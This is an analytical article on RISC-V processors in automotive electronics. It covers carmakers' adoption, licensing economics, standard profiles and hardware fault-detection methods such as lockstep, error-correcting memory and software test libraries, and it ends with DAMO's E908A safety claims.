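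Dongfeng developed the DF30, a multi-core RISC-V chip for engine control. By September 2026 it had finished validating the chip on several models and planned to start mass production that year. An engine controller has to time fuel injection and ignition to the rotation of the crankshaft, and a fault can cut the power while the car is overtaking. Once cars with the DF30 are on sale, it will be better evidence than the M100 that RISC-V can do demanding work in a car.

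In large driver-assistance chips, RISC-V mostly has a supporting role. Horizon Robotics, a Chinese company, uses some RISC-V cores in its mass-produced Journey 6 series, but the main processor is still Arm. The operating system and most of the driving software would not run on the RISC-V cores.

Mobileye's EyeQ Ultra would have been the big exception. The Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems announced the chip in January 2022 as a single computer for a self-driving car. It was to replace the MIPS cores of earlier EyeQ chips with 12 RISC-V cores, each able to run two streams of instructions, according to Electronic Design's *Inside Mobileye's EyeQ Ultra Chip for Future Self-Driving Cars*. Mobileye expected a price below $1,000, prototypes in 2023 and full production in 2025.

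Mobileye has probably dropped the Ultra, although Gasgoo still described it as the company's next-generation chip in September 2026. There is no sign that the Ultra reached production cars in 2025 as planned. In Mobileye's 2024 product portfolio, each system used one to four copies of another chip, the EyeQ6 High. In its annual report for 2025, Mobileye planned to use three of these for Chauffeur, its first system that lets the driver look away from the road. The company also told investors in late 2025 that it had received the first sample of the EyeQ7 High and was designing the EyeQ8, both for more advanced autonomy.

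Mobileye's EyeQ7 High may still have RISC-V cores. When MIPS introduced the P8700, the head of RISC-V International pointed to Mobileye's next EyeQ chip as a device that would benefit from the switch. Until Mobileye confirms this, the EyeQ Ultra should not count as proof that RISC-V already runs self-driving cars. Arm still dominates the market for main automated-driving and cockpit processors, which DAMO wants to enter with the C950A.

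### Why lights and wipers came first

A new processor is most likely to find a buyer where a fault does little harm, testing is cheap and existing suppliers compete mainly on price. Lights and wipers meet these conditions fairly well. Gasgoo notes that such functions are relatively independent of the rest of the car, and that a single failure doesn't make the driver lose control.

Headlight failures can still be dangerous. An analyst might rate the sudden loss of both headlights on an unlit road at S3 for severity, E3 for exposure and C2 for controllability, since most drivers would manage to stop. The total is 8, which gives ASIL-B. But if each lamp has its own chip, one random fault puts out only one lamp, and the driver can still see the road. A fault in a steering controller is much harder to contain, because the car has only one set of front wheels to steer.

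A lighting chip also takes little work to validate. It receives a few commands and switches a few outputs, so a supplier can test most of its behavior on a bench. If the new chip is pin-compatible with the old one, meaning its connections are in the same places, the supplier can keep the same circuit board. Each car needs many such chips, so a carmaker soon learns how reliable they are.

The obstacles in high-end car microcontrollers are mostly software. NXP, Infineon and Renesas hold roughly 70% of this market, according to Ye Qi, a senior manager for vehicle architecture at the Chinese carmaker SAIC. Their chips are closely tied to the tools for AUTOSAR, a standard for organising the software in a car's control units. AUTOSAR separates programs, such as the one that controls the brakes, from the layers beneath them that manage communication and operate the hardware. A carmaker can then,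 in principle, move the braking program to another chip, but somebody has to write and configure the lowest layer for each chip and show that it is safe.

Changing a chip means repeating the hardware design, the basic software and the tests, so a cheaper chip can easily raise the total cost of a project. Ye said that carmakers often "prefer expensive foreign chips over the risk of switching". This is reasonable for the engineer who has to choose. A new chip saves the company a little on each car if it works, but if it fails, the company may have to recall hundreds of thousands of cars and will have to explain why it replaced a part that worked.

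Zijing's chief strategy officer, Xu Xingkui, described the result as a vicious circle in which carmakers don't use Chinese chips because they don't trust them, and don't trust them because the chips have been used so little in cars. Great Wall broke the circle for the M100 by incubating the chip company and helping to define the chip. An independent chipmaker that licenses the E908A would not have that advantage.

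Some of the missing software now exists. Zijing built its own drivers, real-time operating system and development environment for its chips. SemiWiki reported that SiFive's customers can buy an edition of the compiler from IAR, a Swedish toolmaker, that TÜV SÜD has certified for safety work. SYSGO, a German software company, offered its PikeOS operating system for SiFive's automotive cores when they launched. A supplier with ten years of tested code for an Infineon chip still has to port that code to RISC-V.

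Incumbent chipmakers could also remove part of the obstacle by adopting RISC-V themselves. Infineon announced its own RISC-V microcontroller platform, the AURIX RC1, in November 2026 (Liu, 2026, *Infineon's first RISC-V automotive MCU is built for a decade-plus production run*). Software suppliers have more reason to support RISC-V if Infineon's customers need it, but chips with DAMO's cores would then face a much stronger RISC-V competitor.

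Ye expects a better opportunity for newcomers between 2026 and 2028, when carmakers will be moving to a central computer with a zone controller for each region of the car. They will have to select new chips for these controllers anyway, which removes much of the cost of switching. He expects more than 30% of new cars to have this layout by 2027. Great Wall's chip company also plans to make the M300 for zone controllers.

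The market is still small. Gasgoo cites industry data that put sales of RISC-V microcontrollers for cars at about $291 million in 2024, with a forecast of $1.23 billion for 2031, or growth of about 23% a year.

### How much a cheaper licence saves

Published prices for Arm licences vary widely. Industry insiders told Gasgoo that a licence for an Arm core costs from several million yuan to more than 10 million. The same article cites public industry data that put Arm's fees between about one million and ten million dollars, or roughly 7 million to 70 million yuan. The two estimates may cover different things, since a small microcontroller core costs much less than a group of fast ones, and Arm negotiates its contracts privately.

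Besides the licence fee, Arm usually collects a royalty of 1% to 2% of the chip's price. The insiders put the licence fee for a commercial RISC-V core at about a tenth of Arm's, with lower royalties. The saving on each chip depends mostly on how many chips the fee is spread across. The table below assumes the one-tenth ratio and compares a fee of 5 million yuan, plausible for a small core, with one of 70 million yuan ($10 million). The last row uses the highest possible number of M100s in Great Wall's plan.

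| Chips sold | Saving per chip if Arm charges 5 million yuan | Saving per chip if Arm charges 70 million yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.50 yuan | 63 yuan |
| 10 million | 0.45 yuan | 6.30 yuan |
| 42.5 million | 0.11 yuan | 1.48 yuan |

The royalty adds little to this. On a chip that sells for 10 yuan, Arm would collect 10 to 20 fen (hundredths of a yuan), so a RISC-V core with no royalty would save at most that much. For a simple lighting chip that sells in the tens of millions, the total saving is perhaps 20 or 30 fen per chip. That may be enough to win an order where suppliers constantly undercut each other, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone to replace the chip in the brakes. A chip that sells in small numbers benefits far more from the lower fee.

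However, companies still have to pay for safety work, compilers, drivers and testing. Like the licence fee, these are largely fixed costs, so they add the most per chip when few chips are sold. If 20 engineers, each costing 800,000 yuan a year, worked on safety certification for four years (the middle of Li Weili's range), the bill would be 64 million yuan, about the same as the entire licence saving in the expensive case above.

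A company that licenses a certified core pays only a share of that cost, because the core's designer can spread it across all its customers. This is a good argument for a product like the E908A, provided DAMO's evidence is complete enough for chipmakers to reuse.

The costs also continue after the car goes on sale. In *For Automakers, RISC-V Isn't Just About Ownership* (Wasson, 2026), the chief executive of MIPS points out that a vehicle platform can stay in production for more than ten years and on the road for much longer. Someone has to maintain the software until the last car is scrapped. If the chip supplier stops supporting its product after five years, a discount on the licence won't solve the carmaker's problem.

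Wasson argues that these long lifetimes favour RISC-V. Many companies can sell processors with the same open instruction set, so a carmaker could change suppliers without rewriting its software, and could use that threat in negotiations. Wasson sells RISC-V cores and so has an interest in this conclusion, but his reasoning is sound, provided that software written for one company's RISC-V chip runs on another's. A carmaker that uses only Arm chips can also change suppliers, though every supplier needs a licence from Arm.

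### What carmakers want from RISC-V

Ding Ke, a senior chip-development engineer at the large Chinese carmaker Changan, told a conference on 16 September 2026 that the company had evaluated RISC-V cores in detail in 2022. Changan found that RISC-V microcontrollers already had more computing power than Arm ones and roughly matched them in real-time performance, according to Gasgoo's *Cockpit-Driving Fusion and RISC-V Open-Source Architecture are Key to Breaking Through* (2026). Ding did not name the cores compared, so the result is hard to generalise.

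On a RISC-V core with a five-stage pipeline, the program reached the function that handles an interrupt within 120 clock cycles, or 0.6 microseconds at 200 MHz, which is fast enough for most control jobs. The 20 cycles listed for XuanTie's E907, which also has five stages, probably measure something else, because a program usually has to save its current work after the core reacts and before the handling function starts.

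Changan nonetheless decided not to replace the main processors in its large chips with RISC-V ones. It used RISC-V's support for custom instructions to build a prototype accelerator for in-car AI, which multiplies grids of numbers with little delay. The accelerator saves time and power by using shorter numbers, of 8 or 16 bits. Ding wants Changan to choose which cores and extensions go into its chips, even if other companies design and manufacture the chips. He says he wants to lower the price of processors, and a carmaker that knows what is inside a chip can at least negotiate over the parts.

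A core designer such as DAMO therefore has to convince both the chipmaker that pays for the licence and the carmaker that may specify the core. Great Wall has taken this furthest with Zijing. Zijing says the M100's adaptability shortened development by about 40% and brought mass production forward by almost 12 months, though part of the gain may have come from working closely with its main customer.

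SAIC's Ye is more concerned about the risk of the change itself. Wei Hao, head of intelligent hardware at Geely's research institute, would judge RISC-V by the same criteria as any new technology, including performance, safety, development time and the cost of long-term maintenance. He suggested starting with one well-defined control function and comparing the RISC-V chip with the existing one on performance, power consumption and the work of adapting software. Geely would use RISC-V more widely only after that comparison. Gasgoo's *RISC-V, How to Define Standards?* (2026) reported in November that he also wants the companies to agree at the outset who supplies the chip's security, drivers and development tools.

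Wei's list is a good test because it covers everything the replacement involves. A core that scores well on a benchmark can still be the worse choice if its software drivers are six months late.

### Fragmentation and shared profiles

RISC-V's base instruction set has only about 40 instructions. Designers add standard extensions, such as those for multiplication or for operating on many numbers at once, and can also add their own instructions. For example, a program that uses T-Head's additions to the XuanTie 910 runs faster but will not run on a SiFive core, which makes it harder for the customer to switch suppliers.

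If every company does this, RISC-V software splits into small groups of programs that each run on only one company's processors. Huxiu's *英伟达Vera CPU即将进入中国客户下单系统，中国RISC-V高性能计算迎战* (2026) compares these groups to islands. Arm avoids much of this problem because it controls its instruction set and can require compatibility, while RISC-V companies have to agree on compatibility among themselves.

Xia Xianzhao, chief expert at CATARC, a Chinese automotive research and standards organisation, distinguishes between fragmented instructions and fragmented tools. Instructions are fragmented when two chips support different extensions, so the same program can't run on both. Tools are fragmented when each chip needs its own compiler, debugger and licences, so engineers repeat eight or ten steps of adaptation for every product even if the instructions are similar. Both problems can reduce the savings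 a carmaker expects from an open standard.

The main remedy for the first problem is a profile, a fixed list of extensions that every processor in a given class must support. A software company can compile a program once for the profile and expect it to run on all of them. Designers may still add instructions, but software written for the profile doesn't depend on them. RISC-V International's RVA23 is a profile for 64-bit processors that run operating systems such as Linux and Android. TMTPost's *中国RISC-V，百花齐放* credits RVA23 with unifying a fragmented architecture. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, released an edition with native RISC-V support in April 2026.

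At least one Chinese company has shipped a 40-core server processor that conforms fully to RVA23 and has no custom instructions. The company gave up a way to distinguish its processor from others in the hope that software would keep running on it for years. ESWIN's S500A also supports RVA23, which should make it easier to use for entertainment or navigation in a car.

RVA23 is much less useful for the chips that RISC-V companies are selling to carmakers in large numbers. A 32-bit microcontroller core such as SiFive's E6-A cannot conform to RVA23, which is a 64-bit profile, and does not need most of what Android requires. A profile also covers only the instructions, not the AUTOSAR drivers for a chip or the safety evidence for a compiler, so two cores with the same profile may still require very different amounts of work.

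China began drafting a RISC-V standard for automotive chips in 2026, after two years of technical discussions. The working group first met in Tianjin in May. Xia considers profiles its most urgent task and imagines a dictionary from which designers would pick a set of extensions for each purpose, such as a chassis microcontroller or a self-driving chip. Zijing's Xu agrees that standards come first. In May, his company joined Great Wall and others in opening a centre to work on standards and tests.

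The experts disagree about which instructions to standardize. Most established extensions come from foreign companies, which designed them for their own applications, and Xia argues that they don't fully suit the Chinese market. Some experts want to replace parts of them with a new set based on Chinese experience. That could produce better instructions for Chinese cars, and Xia insists that he wants a global system rather than a closed one. But if the Chinese profiles differ from the international ones, a carmaker that can move its software between Chinese chips might still have to rewrite it for one from Infineon, and the freedom to change suppliers that Wasson describes would apply only among Chinese suppliers.

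## How a processor detects its own faults, and the problem DAMO described in September 2026

A core that supports every instruction a shared profile requires can still develop a fault after five years on the road. To catch such faults, chip designers add a second core that repeats the work, store extra bits with every word of memory, or have the core run small test programs on itself. The test programs need much less silicon than a second core. In September 2026, Li Weili, the DAMO processor architect, explained why these programs are hard to get right.

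### One stuck wire

Suppose a core calculates the torque for lane centring in tenths of a newton-metre. It adds 3 and 6, which should give 9 (01001 in binary), or 0.9 newton-metres. But a failed wire in the adder keeps the leftmost of these five bits at 1, which is called a stuck-at-1 fault. The adder produces 11001, or 25, and the steering system receives a request for 2.5 newton-metres. A safety island that checks only whether the torque is under a cap of 3 newton-metres would let this request through.

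The same core could also run for hours without making a mistake. If the right answer is 19, which is 10011 in binary, the leftmost bit should be 1 anyway. Even a wrong answer does no harm if the program overwrites it before using it. The fault matters only if that wire should carry a 0 and the wrong value reaches something important.

Engineers study this by fault injection, which means introducing one fault into a simulated circuit and comparing the result with a fault-free run. *Who Checks the Checker?* (Rogenmoser, Sauter and colleagues, 2026) reports 100,000 simulations of a small RISC-V microcontroller, each with one randomly chosen bit flipped. With no protection, and not counting flips in the memory itself, 12.3% of the flips made the program fail and another 2.7% left a wrong value in memory. The other 85% had no effect on the program being run.

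The table follows the stuck wire and three other faults through the main safety mechanisms.

| Fault | Lockstep | Error-correcting memory | Software test library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire in the adder stuck at 1 | alarm when a wrong result leaves the core | no, it stores the wrong result faithfully | at the next run, if a test needs a 0 on that wire |
| Bit flipped once in a core register | alarm if the wrong value leaves the core | no | rarely, since the program has usually overwritten the bit by then |
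| Bit flipped in memory | no, both cores read the same wrong word | corrects it when the core reads the word | no |
| Mistake in the core's design | no | no | no, the expected results come from the same design |

### Lockstep, step by step

*On-line Self-test Mechanism for Dual-Core Lockstep System-on-Chips* (Floridia and Sanchez, 2020) describes the usual arrangement, which pairs a main core with an identical checker core. The main core runs the program and controls the rest of the chip. The checker core receives the same instructions and data, but its outputs go only to a set of comparators.

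Registers delay the checker's inputs, by two clock cycles in Floridia and Sanchez's design, so the checker adds 3 and 6 slightly later than the main core. Other registers delay a copy of the main core's outputs by the same amount, so both results reach the comparator together. The main core's 11001 doesn't match the checker's 01001, so the comparator raises an alarm.

At 400 MHz, two cycles last 5 billionths of a second. When the alarm goes off, the wrong value is already on its way to memory or to the steering system, but a motor takes far longer than two cycles to turn a wheel. Floridia and Sanchez give 10 to 150 milliseconds as the time available to detect an ASIL-D fault and react to it.

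The comparator can't identify which core is right, so the chip can't just keep running. Resetting both cores is enough if radiation flipped a bit. But if a wire is stuck, the alarm would soon return, and it is safer to withdraw the steering request and alert the driver. In a chip with three cores, the two that agree can outvote the faulty one, and the chip can keep running. Rogenmoser and colleagues protected their microcontroller this way with uses such as spacecraft in mind, which can't stop safely when a fault occurs.

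According to Gasgoo, Li said that lockstep is simple in principle but doubles area and power. That is true of the core but not of the whole chip. In Rogenmoser and colleagues' unprotected microcontroller, the memory takes up half of the circuit area and the core a fifth. A second core would therefore add about 20% to the circuit area, plus the comparators. Even that increase would matter to a supplier that competes over a few fen per chip.

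Lockstep is most common with small cores. Andreasyan and colleagues call it the dominant mechanism for ASIL-D and cite the D45-SE, from Andes of Taiwan, as a RISC-V example.

### Faults that lockstep misses

Lockstep can detect a fault only if the two cores fail differently. A brief dip in the supply voltage affects both cores, and could cause the same mistake in both if they were at the same point in the program. The two-cycle delay helps because the dip then hits them during different instructions. The delay doesn't help with a design error such as GhostWrite, or with a wrong word from memory that both cores use.

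The comparators can also fail. One that is stuck on "equal" is a latent fault, so the chip has to test its comparators from time to time. A full test of a 32-bit comparator takes 66 pairs of inputs, and in 64 of them the two numbers must differ by one bit. Healthy cores in lockstep never produce different numbers, so an ordinary program can supply only the two matching pairs. The programs that Floridia and Sanchez tried detected no more than about 72% of the comparator faults.

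Floridia and Sanchez solved this with a small circuit on the checker's input. During a test, it swaps one instruction for another, so that the checker stores a different number from the main core and the comparator should report a mismatch. The checker's outputs control nothing else, so the test can't disturb the car. Coverage rose to 99.5%, and the circuit took up less than 2% of the lockstep processor's area. But the circuit can switch comparators off, which is dangerous outside a test, so they also had to analyse its faults.

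Rogenmoser and colleagues tried to end this regress by having the mechanisms check one another. In their three-core microcontroller, each core encodes its own data before the vote, so an encoding error looks like a faulty core and a voting error looks like a damaged code word. When they injected faults into the voting and decoding circuits, 16.3% of the faults caused a failure without this overlap and 0.26% with it. The remaining failures all came from one status signal that nothing else on the chip used.

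### Split-lock and smaller checkers

Much of a car's software doesn't need a second core to check it. A split-lock design, such as SiFive's E6-AS, can run two cores either as a checked pair or independently. Andreasyan and colleagues still list split-lock among the open research directions for RISC-V, but a certified product is already on sale, so the open questions are probably about bigger and more flexible versions.

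Running the cores in lockstep halves the listed performance of the C1296, a chip with ten Arm cores that the Chinese company Black Sesame makes for driver assistance and cockpit functions. CNX Software's *Black Sesame Technologies Wudang C1200 “cross-domain” automotive SoCs* lists its speed as up to 32K DMIPS, a rough measure based on an old benchmark called Dhrystone, or 16K DMIPS in lockstep, when five of the ten cores only check the others. The eight-core C1236 has the same two figures, so they are probably approximate. The specifications list ASIL-D for the processor cores but only ASIL-B for the chip as a whole.

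The RISC-V cluster in *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* (2023) enters or leaves lockstep in under 400 clock cycles, which is less than a microsecond at 400 MHz. A program could run the cores in lockstep for a steering calculation, then separately to process images. The simplest version adds only 1.3% to the cluster's area because it uses the existing cores. Nothing compares the cores' results while they run separately, so the software has to return them to lockstep before any task in which an error could hurt someone.

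Lockstep takes up an especially large amount of extra chip area when used with large, fast cores that execute instructions out of order, because the checker has to be as large as the core it checks. *PEEK* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses four small RISC-V cores to check a big one. The big core logs the values it loads and stores, and records its registers at intervals, which divides the program into segments. A small core reruns one segment from the recorded registers, using the logged values, and checks that it ends with the same register values as the big core. Each small core is slower than the big one, but the four can work on different segments at once.

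The small cores add 27.3% to the big core's area and 29.4% to its power, and programs take about 2% longer. Wang and colleagues also simulated two reduced cores in lockstep that together fit into the same area, and programs took 31% to 63% longer.

The operating system was the difficult part to check. *MEEK* (2025), the predecessor of *PEEK*, checked only ordinary programs. Wang and colleagues found that this left nearly all of their embedded test programs below the 90% coverage needed for ASIL-B, even though the operating system takes up little of the running time. Operating-system code uses hundreds of control registers, and copying all of them to the small cores at every checkpoint roughly halved the processor's speed. *PEEK* copies only the registers that have changed.

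Wang and colleagues then injected 50,000 to 100,000 faults per test program into the gates of the big core. The small cores detected more than 65% of them, mostly within two microseconds. About 30% had no effect, and under 2% crashed the system before a small core could detect them. Excluding the harmless faults, coverage is roughly 97%. To reach the 99% needed for ASIL-D, the chip has to catch the crashes some other way, for instance with a watchdog timer, which resets the chip when the software stops responding. Relying on such a mechanism is reasonable, but it means *PEEK* can't entirely replace lockstep by itself.

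### Error-correcting codes

Memory only has to return what the core stored, so it doesn't need a complete second copy. A few extra bits per word are enough to find and repair an error.

For example, a memory might protect four data bits with three check bits. Each check bit covers three of the data bits and makes the number of 1s in its group even. When the core reads the word, the memory repeats the checks. If one data bit has flipped, the combination of failed checks identifies it:

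| Flipped data bit | Check on bits 1, 2, 4 | Check on bits 1, 3, 4 | Check on bits 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails | fails | passes |
| 2 | fails | passes | fails |
| 3 | passes | fails | fails |
| 4 | fails | fails | fails |

If only one check fails, the check bit itself has flipped and the data is fine. The memory can repair the word by flipping the wrong bit back.

Longer words need proportionally fewer check bits. Six are enough to locate any single error in a 32-bit word, and with a seventh the memory can also detect two errors, but not repair them. Rogenmoser and colleagues used seven and added a scrubber, a circuit that periodically reads through the whole memory and repairs single errors before a second one can hit the same word.

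This made their chip 22% larger. Across the entire chip, including the memory, the share of flipped bits that caused a failure fell from 12.5% to 0.35%. The drop was this large because over 90% of the chip's bits are in its memory. The codes did almost nothing for faults elsewhere. If the core calculates 25 instead of 9, the memory stores 25 with check bits that match it, so the codes don't detect the error.

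### How a core tests itself

A software test library (STL) checks a core for permanent faults without comparing it against a second core. To find the stuck wire in the adder, a test routine has to perform an addition whose correct result has a 0 in that position, such as 3 + 6. It then has to move the result from the adder to a place where the program can check it.

The routine combines all its results into a single number, called a signature, because storing the right answer to every test would take too much memory. For example, after each test it might rotate a 32-bit number by one place and then flip every bit for which the new result has a 1. At the end, it compares the signature with a stored value that engineers obtained by simulating a healthy core. If the two differ, the software reports a fault and the chip moves to its safe state. Several errors could in theory cancel out, though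 with 32 bits this should be very rare.

An STL misses some faults that lockstep catches. If the STL runs ten times a second, a new fault may go undetected for up to a tenth of a second. A flipped bit will often cause harm and disappear between two runs, so a core without lockstep needs some other protection against these brief faults, or evidence that few of them are dangerous.

Lockstep chips use STLs too, to find faults that have not yet produced a wrong output. These chips usually also have circuits that test the hardware when the driver starts the car. According to Floridia and Sanchez, these circuits normally require a reset afterwards, which makes them unsuitable for use while the car is moving.

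Engineers measure an STL's coverage by running it on a simulated core that has one fault, repeating this for thousands of other faults and counting how many it detects. In *A Novel Approach for faster diagnostic coverage closure*, Lenka, Kumar C and colleagues describe doing this at Samsung for the part of an automotive core that executes instructions. They ran one of the more than 5,000 tests in their library, a test of loading and storing data, and it detected 7.03% of the faults. Most of the detected faults were caught by a watchdog because they stopped the program from finishing on time, not because they produced a wrong result. The 7.03% figure leaves out 6,347 faults whose effects the simulator couldn't determine. If those count as undetected, coverage is 6.2%.

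A single test can find many faults, but the next test will find many of the same ones again, and the last few per cent are the hardest to find. Floridia and Sanchez wrote eight tests by hand for a small 32-bit core without caches, each aimed at a different part of it. Together they detected 80.79% of the core's stuck-at faults, more than nine points short of 90%. The tests took up about 18.6 kilobytes and ran for about 44,000 clock cycles.

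### What Li Weili said about test libraries

At an automotive chip conference hosted by Gasgoo on 16 September 2026, Li said that ASIL-B products usually rely on an STL to save area and power. He said the library has to reach 90% diagnostic coverage while the area grows by only 10% to 20%, which he called a significant challenge. The library takes up memory but no logic, so the extra area presumably goes to circuits that help it, such as error correction or additional points where a test can read a result.

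Running time is one constraint. A test puts unusual values into the core's registers, and an interrupt could spoil the result, so the core may have to finish a segment before it responds to anything else. Li said that each segment must therefore stay within a few thousand cycles. At 400 MHz, 3,000 cycles take 7.5 microseconds, compared with 0.05 microseconds for the 20-cycle interrupt response of XuanTie's E907. A motor controller that adjusts the current 20,000 times a second has 50 microseconds for each adjustment, so it could probably tolerate a delay of 7.5 microseconds but not 100. Floridia and Sanchez's longest test ran for almost 25,000 cycles, so an engineer would have to split it into eight or nine segments, each of which has to save the program's registers and restore them afterwards.

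Memory is also tight in car microcontrollers. Li said the library has to stay small, which limits the variety of instructions and test cases it can include. This reduces fault coverage, since a rare fault often needs its own test with its own numbers.

Finally, some tests are too dangerous to run. Reading ordinary memory changes nothing, but reading a device's input register may delete a message that the program hasn't yet seen. Writing to a device register may start a motor or permanently burn a setting into the chip. Li warned that such accesses can put hardware into a state it can't return from. The library has to avoid these accesses, even though the circuits that handle them can also fail.

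### Coverage on the design code and on the gates

Li also reported that the same tests achieve higher coverage on a core's design code than on its finished circuit. Engineers write the code at the register-transfer level (RTL), where they specify what the core stores and calculates in each clock cycle. A program then translates it into a netlist, a list of the individual gates and the wires between them. Li said that coverage on the netlist is usually more than 5 points lower and that the gap can reach 10 points.

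An adder shows how this can happen. In the code, it may be a single line that adds two 32-bit numbers, and the obvious places to inject a fault are its inputs and outputs. A few well-chosen additions will set every output bit to both 0 and 1, so they catch any output that is stuck. In the netlist, the same line becomes hundreds of gates, and one of them might matter only when a carry passes through eight positions in a row. If none of the additions produces such a carry, the tests miss a fault in that gate, even though they scored 100% on the code.

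The netlist is closer to the real chip, so its figure is more reliable. But it exists only once the design is fairly complete, and it takes much longer to simulate. Engineers therefore write most of their tests against the code and have to leave a margin. Li recommended detecting at least 95% of faults in the code, which leaves exactly 90% in the netlist if the gap is 5 points, but only 85% if it is 10. A team that expects a 10-point gap would have to detect practically every fault in the code. Even going from 90% to 95% means halving the number of faults that the tests miss.

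Gasgoo's report doesn't name the cores or test libraries behind Li's figures, so the gap may be quite different for other designs. The direction of the gap is plausible, and researchers have also moved towards testing the gates. *MEEK* injected errors only into the data that the big core sends to the small ones, while Wang and colleagues injected them into the gates. A month after Li's talk, DAMO put the E908A's single-point fault metric at over 90%, according to 每经网's *阿里巴巴达摩院发布车规增强处理器玄铁E908A* (2026). The gap matters here too, because a figure just above 90% on the code could fall below the ASIL-B target on the netlist.

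### Predictors, prefetchers and buses

Some parts of a core hardly affect the results of a program. When a branch predictor guesses wrong, the core throws away the work it has started and takes the other path. A stuck wire in the predictor causes more wrong guesses and slows the program, but it doesn't change the results or the signature. Similarly, a prefetcher fetches data before the program asks for it, and if it fetches the wrong data, the program just has to wait. Li named both as difficult for an STL to cover.

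One solution is to argue that these faults are harmless. Wang and colleagues left the branch predictor out of their fault injection because the core corrects wrong predictions by itself. That is enough for most programs, but a brake controller also has to finish on time. Engineers would need to show that it still does so when every prediction is wrong. Otherwise they have to detect the faults, for instance by timing code whose branches a working predictor should predict correctly.

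Excluding faults judged harmless can greatly raise a coverage figure. One of Floridia and Sanchez's tests for the lockstep comparators detected 75.3% of its target faults. Many of the faults it missed were on address wires that never change, because the chip has no memory at those addresses, and some affected only the reset. After the researchers removed these from the count, the same test detected 99.1%. Their reasons were sound, and anyone with the chip's memory map can check most of them, but a buyer can't check them from the final percentage alone.

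Buses, which carry data between the core and the rest of the chip, are difficult for another reason. Li said that when engineers inject a fault into a bus and the fault crosses the boundary of the core, it leaves the test environment. The system outside then corrects the error, so the test reads back the right value every time. The engineers know the fault is there, but they can't count it as detected by the library.

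*Static Structural Analysis and Formal Verification of SoC with Software Safety Mechanisms*, by Ahn, Yoon and colleagues, describes a problem Samsung had with the bus network in one of its safety islands. Engineers injected 6,000 randomly chosen faults, and the hardware detected 66.5% of them. Designers judged another 22.7% to be safe, mostly because those faults affected paths that the chip never uses in practice, but that still wasn't enough for ASIL-B. The software team then added a check that writes a value, reads it back and compares the two. The engineers used formal verification, which proves properties of a circuit mathematically, to show that this check would catch another 4.4%. This brought the share of faults either detected or judged safe to 93.6%.

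Almost a quarter of that total depends on engineering judgement. If the 22.7% are all harmless, the hardware and software together detect about 92% of the remaining faults, which is still above 90%. If the designers were wrong about a tenth of them, the figure would be about 89%. Ahn and colleagues were cautious enough to examine faults that engineers traditionally assume to be safe, but this part of the evidence still depends on how well the reviewers judged those faults.

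Designers can also make hidden logic easier to test. *Optimization of Test Architecture in RISC-V Based System-on-Chip* (Lubrini, 2025), a thesis written with the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, describes adding observation points to the CVA6, an open-source RISC-V core. These are extra outputs at places where the effect of a fault would otherwise disappear inside the circuit. When Lubrini chose the places with a commercial analysis tool, coverage in the arithmetic and logic unit was up to 6.58% higher than with randomly placed points. In the complete execution stage, which also contains many registers, the tool's choices were hardly better than random ones. They helped again, by 18.83%, when Lubrini separated the registers from the rest of the logic. The points were outputs in a simulation. A real chip would need extra circuits to read them, and those circuits would have to fit into Li's 10%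 to 20%.

### Why certification takes three to five years

Li's three to five years cover a repeated cycle in which a company certifies both its development process and its product. At least part of the process has to come first, because an assessor will want records from the whole project and a team can't honestly write those records afterwards.

The measurements are also slow. Running all 5,000 of Samsung's tests against the roughly 61,000 faults that Lenka and colleagues simulated would take about 300 million simulations, for one part of one core. Engineers avoid most of these simulations by dropping a fault once a test has found it, or by taking a random sample, as Ahn and colleagues did. They still have to repeat the work whenever the circuit changes.

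And it will probably change. Suppose a library reaches 95% on the code and 87% on the netlist. The team can write more tests until it runs out of memory or time, and then it has to add hardware. That changes the netlist and introduces new faults, so the team has to update the failure analysis, rerun the fault simulations and revise the safety manual before the assessor can finish. SiFive took 22 months from launching its automotive cores to getting four of them fully certified, and it had presumably done much of the design work before the launch.

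## 19 October 2026: what DAMO announced and what the evidence shows

DAMO launched the E908A 33 days after Li's talk, at the sixth RISC-V China Summit in Shenzhen. The summit drew more than 3,000 people, according to China Daily's *RISC-V summit in Shenzhen highlights China's booming chip design industry* (2026). Meng Jianyi, DAMO's chief scientist, presented the core in a keynote that dealt mostly with servers, AI and software. 网易's *玄铁出货超60亿颗！达摩院补齐软硬生态，重塑RISC-V高端局！* (2026) covers the speech at length but has only a few sentences on the E908A. The summit held a session on automotive electronics the next day, according to Design & Reuse's *Sound Ecosystem and Scenario Breakthroughs*, but the session seems to have produced no technical details about the core.

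DAMO's own text is a short post on the messaging app WeChat, which 每经网 relayed that afternoon. In it, DAMO calls the E908A the first RISC-V processor IP to meet both ASIL-B and ASIL-D, and says the core's single-point fault metric (SPFM) is above 90%, "for the first time in the industry".

The post uses the verb 达到 ("reach" or "meet"). The usual Chinese word for certification, 认证, doesn't appear in 每经网's version, and TechNode wrote in English that the design "supports" the two levels. DAMO hasn't publicly claimed a certificate, though it may have one.

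Most reports list safety islands, domain controllers and vehicle gateways as the intended uses. 21st Century Business Herald's *第六届RISC-V中国峰会* (2026) adds powertrain and chassis. This is significant because the chassis includes the steering and brakes, where ASIL-D matters most.

网易 also reports that the E908A builds on an earlier core, the E908, and is 20% faster than current rivals. The link to the E908 makes it fairly safe to treat the E908A as a microcontroller core like the E907. It also makes it somewhat less likely that the E908A is the R908A DAMO promised in 2025 under a new name, though DAMO could have changed its plans. The 20% figure is hard to use because DAMO named neither the rivals nor the benchmark.

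### What the 90% probably describes

DAMO's figure of "above 90%" meets the 90% target for ASIL-B but, at face value, falls short of the 99% target for ASIL-D. A company that had reached, say, 99.5% would almost certainly advertise it, although the wording doesn't rule it out.

Most likely, the figure describes a single core that tests itself with a software test library (STL), and a chipmaker reaches ASIL-D by running two of the cores in lockstep. This is an inference that DAMO hasn't confirmed. The main evidence is Li's talk, in which he described these as the usual routes to the two levels and said an STL needs 90% coverage. Gasgoo reported that he ended by asking more companies to offer microcontroller cores for both levels, so DAMO was evidently thinking about the two together a month before the launch.

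This reading also explains why DAMO would boast about a number that is only the minimum for ASIL-B. Li had called it a significant challenge to get a single core past 90% with test programs, while doing so with two cores in lockstep is unremarkable.

The two levels may also refer to different kinds of fault. The E908A may combine an ASIL-D development process with ASIL-B protection against random faults, as SiFive's E6-AB does. If so, a chipmaker could use it in a gateway but would need to add much more protection before using it in the brakes. DAMO's wording fits both this reading and the lockstep one, but lockstep seems more likely because 21st Century Business Herald lists the chassis among the uses.

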